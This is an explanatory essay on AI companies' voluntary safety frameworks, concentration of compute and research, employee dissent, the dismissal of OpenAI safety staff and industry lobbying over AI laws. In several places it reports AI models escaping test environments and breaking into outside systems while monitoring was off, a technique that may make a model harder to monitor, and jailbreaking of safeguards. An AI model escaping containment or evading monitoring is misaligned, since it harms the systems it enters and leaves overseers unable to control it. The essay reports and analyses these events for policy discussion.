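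The companies have a fair defence, because the science of testing AI is young. Tests written into law in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. But this defence also weakens the companies' own promises, because if nobody can yet test reliably for a dangerous ability, a company can't be sure it will notice when its model crosses the threshold at which it promised to act. The defence is also a poor argument against laws that don't rely on tests, such as those that make developers liable for damage or protect employees who report problems.

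Yew and Judge show what companies said and how it could help them, but they don't show that any legislator held back because of it. The quotation from Amodei's letter also makes him sound more hostile to Senate Bill 1047 than he was. After the legislature amended the bill, he thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A good test of the fourth charge would be to compare places where companies made voluntary promises early with similar places where they did not. If binding laws came just as soon and were just as strict in the first group, the promises probably didn't delay or weaken regulation. California's experience can be read either way. Safety frameworks were voluntary until Senate Bill 53 made them compulsory for large developers, so a voluntary practice became the basis for a law. But the law still lets each company set its own thresholds,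 which is roughly what an industry that wanted to influence it would have asked for. Yew and Judge's account will look less convincing if legislators later set stricter thresholds themselves, and much stronger if they leave the thresholds to the companies for years, even after serious accidents.

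## The view that voluntary safety commitments are useful

Defenders of safety frameworks usually make modest claims for them. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. He thought governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves, and that companies could find out in the meantime which rules were practical. Karnofsky has a stake in the question, because he joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

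He also saw if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People who expect it to happen next year and people who think it never will can both accept such a promise, because the company has to put the safeguard in place only if a model gains the dangerous ability.

### How a framework works

A company that follows a safety framework goes through five steps for each danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes at length, is a typical example. For biological weapons, the steps are roughly these:

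1. *Name a threat.* A model might give advice that only a human expert can give now, so that many more people could make a biological weapon.
2. *Set a capability threshold.* OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself with the right equipment.
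3. *Test the model.* OpenAI tries to find out what the model can do when testers get the best out of it.
4. *Apply the matching safeguard.* At High, OpenAI promises strong protection against misuse before release, and security controls during development. At Critical, it promises safeguards against misuse during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.
5. *Delay if the safeguard isn't ready.* OpenAI says it will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not ready is a *pause commitment*.

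Words such as "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. Karnofsky's example of a threshold is more exact. He asks whether the model would give someone with a college education but no special expertise a better than 10% chance of success, given about $50,000 and six months.

Testing is the hardest step. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in chats with novices to learn where the novices get stuck, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky was writing, most companies used simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

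Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that answers them badly is very unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but one that answers them well may only have textbook knowledge. Once models improve enough to pass these tests, the company can neither rule out the danger nor show that it is real. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

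Safeguards need testing as well. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often *jailbreak* a model, or get it to break its rules by wording a request cleverly. A company can ask a separate team to try this and accept the safeguard only if the team fails. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would need protection from theft, because anyone with a copy of its parameters can train the refusals out of it.

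Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best for a small number of distinct catastrophes that a company can prevent, and less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents. Much of the harm that critics of AI companies care about most, such as discrimination and lost wages, builds up this way.

### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR published its latest comparison of the frameworks in December 2025. It checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements.

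| Element | Companies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of the model's parameters from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
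| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Effort to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company had a way to change its policy, but four had set no conditions for halting development. A policy is also counted as having an element even if its version is weak, so the frameworks differ more than these totals show.

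The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, though only six of the twelve include the last. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue aims of their own, while Cohere concentrates on more ordinary dangers such as malware and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely more on numerical test scores than the others do.

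Small differences in wording can matter a lot. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Meta's thresholds depended on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a Meta model that gave dangerous help would not meet the threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help. If every company used Meta's wording, the industry could pass a dangerous level of capability in small steps without any company crossing its own threshold.

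At least six of the twelve companies, including Meta and Anthropic, have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

### Why defenders want companies to write them

When the first companies wrote frameworks, nobody had much experience of testing for these dangers or knew how much protection was enough. Defenders say companies learn this by trying. A company that publishes a threshold has to design a test for it, and one that promises a safeguard has to work out how long it will take to build. Anthropic reported that several teams, including security, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected many of the early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Such mistakes are easier to correct in a company's policy than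 in a law.

Defenders also expect companies to copy one another's good practices. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Governments had also asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit, so rivalry was not the only reason companies adopted them.

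Companies are most likely to copy safety measures that cost little. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* summarises Karnofsky's view that a frontier developer can reduce risk by inventing cheap, practical safeguards that other companies might adopt. Such safeguards would matter even among selfish companies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, racing was worth 1 more to each company than caution, whatever its rival did. If research raised the payoff from caution by more than 1, both companies would choose caution, even without penalties or trust.

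But companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

Finally, written policies give legislators something to work from. According to Williams and Freund, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The legal requirements resemble the frameworks. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, asks for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR (2026) notes that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027,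 requires more detailed frameworks than California's.

Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that regulators might be able to write rules based on tested if-then commitments in about two years. California passed its law after only one year, but legislators adopted the form of the companies' frameworks and left most of the content to the companies. They had already passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed, so the frameworks may have influenced what the later law required more than whether it passed.

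### Thresholds, judgement and amendments

Companies write their own thresholds, so a company that expects its next model to be good at biology can set the biology threshold high. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a company could even state, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply with California's law. Defenders can reply that outsiders can at least criticize a published threshold. Nobody outside Meta could have objected to the word "uniquely" if Meta had kept its policy private. Karnofsky also wanted government institutes and independent scientists to publish their own thresholds, which outsiders could compare with the companies' thresholds.

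Companies also judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises. If a model just reaches a threshold, the company may have to pay for expensive safeguards or delay a release, so it has a strong reason to find that the model falls just short. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing its policy. Williams and Freund welcome the risk reports that the new policy requires, but say that for now Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". A company's internal judges may also lack independence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, though OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

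Some companies have let outsiders test their systems from the inside. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. These checks are much better than a company's own word, but they depend on the company continuing to invite outside evaluators.

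The most serious objection is that a company can amend its policy whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks individual commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the roughly 300 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had illustrated one threshold with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

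The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each counts as a strengthening, the changes in the two directions roughly balance, although a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to delay a release. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because language models did much of it and only Zhu checked the results against the documents.

Defenders answer that a policy about a new technology has to change, and that it is better for a company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it won't honour. Publication should also make a company reluctant to weaken a promise, because employees and journalists will notice. But Zhu found that in 64% of cases a reader could not tell from the company's own account of a revision how a commitment had changed, although in about half of those cases the account mentioned the general type of commitment. The change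 was unclear for 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, so companies avoid some of the embarrassment that is supposed to restrain them.

### Has a framework ever forced a costly safeguard?

The strongest evidence for this view would be an expensive safeguard that a company adopted only because its framework required it. It is hard to show that the framework was the only reason, since the company may also have wanted to please customers, obey a law or avoid repeating an accident.

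Anthropic's stronger protections of May 2025 are probably the best evidence that voluntary commitments are useful. They included *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate to keep the protections working, and the classifiers sometimes blocked customers with legitimate questions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like its safety policy. He helped run that policy, so he has reason to think well of it, but he says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. No American law required Anthropic to follow the policy at the time. The protections are still in place, although Anthropic withdrew its promise of some more demanding ones in 2026.

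In a more dramatic case, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring every token that its most capable models processed in training, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. The safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*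 (2026).

But OpenAI had other reasons to act. In July, another of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's monitoring was not running. OpenAI probably added the new monitoring more because of that breach than because of the framework. California's law had also required OpenAI to comply with its framework since January, so the delay isn't evidence of what a purely voluntary promise would have achieved. And OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models.

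Internal records could show whether executives had planned to release Astra sooner and changed their minds because of the framework. Comparing two developers with equally capable models would also help if only one developer had promised a safeguard, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have frameworks, so there is no obvious frontier company to compare them with.

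## Who decides what AI is built and studied

Frontier developers are hard to compare with one another partly because there are so few of them. Their small number doesn't prove that the people who run them decide what AI becomes, because a company can dominate a market without steering it. A city's only electricity supplier, for example, has no say in what people cook for dinner. To show that a small group steers AI, we would need evidence that its members could have taken AI in a different direction and that others would have had to follow.

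### Money, chips and models

Most private investment in AI is American. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Quartz, using the same report, puts the American share at $285.9 billion, or about 83%, and the Chinese share at $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure understates the country's spending because it excludes government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. These totals help explain why so few developers in other countries can keep up. They don't show who makes the decisions, because a large investor can have little say. Amazon and Google, for example, hold shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes.

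Computing power is a better measure, because nobody can train a frontier model without it. Epoch AI tracks who owns the specialised chips, though its records are incomplete. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. But companies rent out many of these chips or use them for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates how much computing power the leading developers had for their own use.

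| Developers | Share of the world's working AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Those three and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta | probably under 50% |

Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

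OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, but both can switch suppliers, which limits the chip owners' power over them. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its suppliers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Musk's xAI made that deal even though Anthropic is a competitor and doesn't share his strong opinions about how AI should develop.

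Manufacturing is the tightest bottleneck. Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The foundry could halt frontier AI by closing, but it has little power to choose AI's direction. For example, it has no obvious influence over whether a hospital's AI replaces radiologists or helps them.

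The developers' share of computing power may grow quickly. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Chip makers may not be able to supply that much, but if they did, anyone trying a different approach on the same scale would struggle to find the hardware.

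Universities have fallen far behind companies in building AI models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Stanford HAI's latest report, which counts "notable" models rather than the largest, still puts industry's share above 90%.

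However, "industry" includes many rivals. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30. The count also gives equal weight to a model that changed what everyone else built and one that copied it. Outsiders often can't tell which is which because, as the United Nations University notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing details such as the size of their models and training data.

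### What scientists work on

Companies may also influence AI by changing what scientists study. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs that the field was concentrating on fewer topics. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted online by August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used an algorithm to sort them into several hundred topics by vocabulary.

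One of the diversity measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares. If four topics each make up 25% of a field's work, the sum is 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the sum is 0.52, so a higher number means a narrower field. Other measures also accounted for how different the topics were from each other.

On most measures, the diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, though the number of papers kept growing fast. Klinger and his colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers from 2015 onwards and found that papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies did more work on language, images, advertising and recommendations, while universities did more on health and on the ethics and law of AI. Companies also did more than their share of research on adversarial attacks,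 which are inputs designed to fool a model, so they weren't ignoring safety altogether.

The difference between companies and universities is less clear among individual organisations. A comparison of 188 organisations, adjusted for how many papers each had published, found that companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but only five of those 15 results were statistically significant. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations in the data, along with Google and Microsoft.

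Those universities may have been following the companies' money, or just a method that worked. Deep learning took off partly because it ran well on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games, a fit that no AI executive planned. A field can therefore narrow without anybody steering it, although the companies with the most chips and data had good reason to like the result.

A more recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded them. From 2018 to 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022.

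On these figures, governments and charities paid for far more published AI research than companies did. But acknowledgements miss a lot of company-funded research, because a scientist employed by Google has no need to acknowledge a grant from it. Ahmed and his co-authors counted authors' employers instead and found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry. Neither method counts the work companies keep secret, which may include their most important research.

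Company-funded papers are also cited more often. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers were also slightly more likely to cite other company-funded work. This could mean that company funding influences what other researchers study, or that companies are good at choosing strong researchers and can pay for bigger experiments. Both are probably true to some extent, but citation counts can't show how much each contributes.

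Governments ask people who study AI's effects on society for advice, so the funding of these researchers raises a different worry. In a 2021 paper comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four prominent universities had received money from large technology companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

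Tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills. A grant from Google to a computer scientist may have no such purpose, and a financial tie doesn't show that a professor changed her conclusions. It would be stronger evidence of influence if professors dropped projects critical of the industry after getting a grant, or started them after losing one.

In 2020 Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models that Timnit Gebru had written with colleagues inside and outside the company. Gebru left during the dispute. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The paper came out anyway and became one of the best-known criticisms of such models.

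### What the public says it wants

If the public steered AI, developers would probably move more slowly. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally.

People can be concerned about AI without wanting a change of course, so a question that Gallup asked in spring 2025 is more useful. It had people choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner in the survey was a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so it is unlikely that the sponsor was seeking this answer.

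The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. We should be more careful with a campaign group's poll, but this one agrees fairly well with Gallup's.

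Answering these questions didn't require people to give anything up. Someone might choose safety rules in a survey and still be annoyed when a company delays a better chatbot, and the Gallup result might have been different if the question had mentioned China. The polls are also about speed and risk, so we can learn little from them about whether people want AI to replace workers or assist them. All of them predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Concern has probably grown since then.

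Even with those reservations, the wide gap between what people say and what companies are doing is good evidence that public opinion hasn't steered AI so far. It is much weaker evidence that a few leaders have, because two companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma will race even if neither they nor the public want a race.

### Objections from inside

Employees see decisions that outsiders don't, so they are good witnesses to how much choice their leaders have, but they may lose a lot by talking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which was often worth far more than their salaries. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

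Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity. It dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. We can't take former employees' silence before then as a sign that they were satisfied.

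Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was freer to speak. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

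Coxon's account gives less support to the idea of a self-serving elite than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is close to the view that competition leaves leaders little choice. He also thought the companies were making the pressure worse, because there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

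In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down if necessary. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder.

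OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement asking the US government for a way to control the pace of AI development, so their employees didn't need much courage to sign it. Signing was more awkward at Meta. According to *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Meta's chief scientist signed, but Zuckerberg argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. The leaders evidently disagree about where AI should go. A critic could reply that the statement is a convenient excuse for people who want to keep building, but it at least commits them to a claim we can test by watching whether they support tools for slowing down when someone proposes them.

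### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine what happened.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not made the details public.

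The researchers gave their side in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
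- Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models *monitorable*, which mainly means that people can still read a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

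They also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees. The three cases also differ. Retaliation for working closely with outsiders would explain Korbak's dismissal, and perhaps Balesni's, better than it explains Wang's. Still, OpenAI could easily have reduced the doubt by letting an independent person read its investigation and report whether the evidence supported the dismissals.

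The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to end its work with METR. They reminded the company that Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The work has not ended so far, since OpenAI named METR as one of its evaluators in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak up, which is much harder to check because the evidence would be complaints that people didn't make.

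Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they show that leaders have a lot of power over individual researchers. Leaders have less power over researchers who act together. A mass threat to leave brought Altman back in 2023, and the same kind of threat could also work against a chief executive.

### Rivals, and what would settle the question

Staff who leave can also start competitors. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, with safety as its main selling point. Their departure showed that OpenAI's leaders couldn't keep the technology to themselves. But Anthropic also went on to train ever larger language models, so the split had less effect on what was built than on who built it. By 2026 Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for the lead.

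Chinese developers also limit what American executives can decide. By March 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on the measure Quartz reports. China's share of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to the United Nations University. If every leader in San Francisco decided not to build some ability, a developer in Hangzhou might well build it and could release it as an open-weight model. This makes it hard to believe that a few Americans can stop AI from developing in a direction that is profitable and technically feasible. They may still be able to choose which direction gets explored first, and their rivals may then copy them.

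We could test whether leading companies steer AI by checking what their rivals were already working on. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. If DeepSeek's internal records show that it was well on the way to R1 before it heard about o1, OpenAI merely got there first. If DeepSeek changed its plans because of o1, OpenAI's decision affected work beyond the company. We would learn more about steering from the records of a dozen such cases than from market share figures.

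Economists have found that when a star scientist dies unexpectedly, newcomers enter the field with different ideas. Researchers could similarly compare what an AI company and its rivals build before and after a leader leaves for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as illness. If little changes, leaders matter less than their critics think. The best test for academic research would be a lottery among good applicants, run by a funder without enough money or computing power for all of them. The funder could then check whether the winners study different topics from the losers, who have to rely on companies.

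## How far companies shape AI law

A company that can't control what its rivals build may still be able to influence the law, which applies to its rivals too, and AI companies are trying to do so. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. It is much harder to find out how often the lobbying succeeds, and whether companies mostly want weaker rules or rules that hurt their competitors.

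### What experts and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A bad law that no company wanted isn't capture, and neither is heavy lobbying that fails or leads to a good law.

In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees reviewed a list of ways companies might influence policy, added any that were missing, and said which mattered most.

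| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, in private or at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or share only the flattering ones | 9 |
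| Status | Officials defer to executives who seem brilliant or important | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what journalists publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money to campaigns or favours to officials | 4 |

Interviewees said companies set the agenda, for example by telling officials that America will lose an arms race with China if it regulates AI. Some also worried that voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would determine the form of later regulation. That worry was reasonable, since California later based a law on the companies' safety frameworks.

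Interviews are a good way to discover influence that leaves no public record. One expert described dinners that pushed the limits on gifts to officials as far as possible. But we can't measure how much a channel changed any law by counting the experts who name it, and showing them a list may have prompted some of their answers. The answers also date quickly. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, but 18 months later AI investors and executives launched a campaign fund that became one of the industry's main political tools.

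Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are far more alarmed, and want policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture. Some are familiar, such as lobbying and the *revolving door*, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates. Others include sponsoring events, exaggerating what AI can do, and ignoring existing laws. Two researchers independently labelled the mechanisms in the same 100 news articles, then settled their disagreements. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

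These totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Lobbying was presumably more common than the Reuters figure suggests, because lobbyists do much of their work in private and even a very successful meeting may never become a news story.

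Assigning the labels also takes a lot of judgement. On their first reading, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, which made the final labels more reliable, but another team might well have chosen different ones. One mechanism, "playing victim", covers companies that complain in public that rules are unfair, so a company with a good complaint could easily get the same label as one with a bad complaint.

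Neither study measures how much policy changed, and Birhane and colleagues say theirs doesn't try to. Measuring that would require comparing the law that passed with the law that would have passed if the companies had stayed away. Suppose two states each plan a fine of $8 million for dangerous conduct. In one, a widely reported campaign gets the fine down to $7 million. In the other, a private dinner gets it down to $1 million. Someone counting news reports would conclude that the companies had more influence in the first state.

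American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

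Public comments are therefore unlikely to be the main way companies overwhelm regulators with information. But companies may keep their best arguments for private meetings, and a comment can persuade without footnotes. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did.

### What companies said and what they supported

Bills leave a better record, because they let us compare what companies asked for with what legislators did, and what companies say about safety with the rules they will accept.

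In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that regulating AI was essential and suggested that a new agency license the most powerful models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047, California's proposed safety law for the largest models. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry, considers this a sign that the companies' support for regulation was superficial.

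OpenAI's stated reason was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, because a separate law in each state would slow companies down. Someone who sincerely wanted regulation could take this view. But Congress was nowhere near passing such a law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rule over an imperfect one. Altman's later testimony is harder to defend. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of a powerful model would be disastrous, although a licensing agency would have imposed a very similar requirement.

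| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Supported it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Had concerns, then welcomed the signed version | Welcomed the signed version | Became law after the governor negotiated changes |
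| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Senate removed it from a budget bill |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. If only competition kept OpenAI, Google and Meta from being more careful, they should have liked a bill that would have made all of them more careful. They could reply that Chinese developers would have ignored it. That is a fair point about competition between countries, but it doesn't explain why a company would object to a law that also slowed its closest American rivals.

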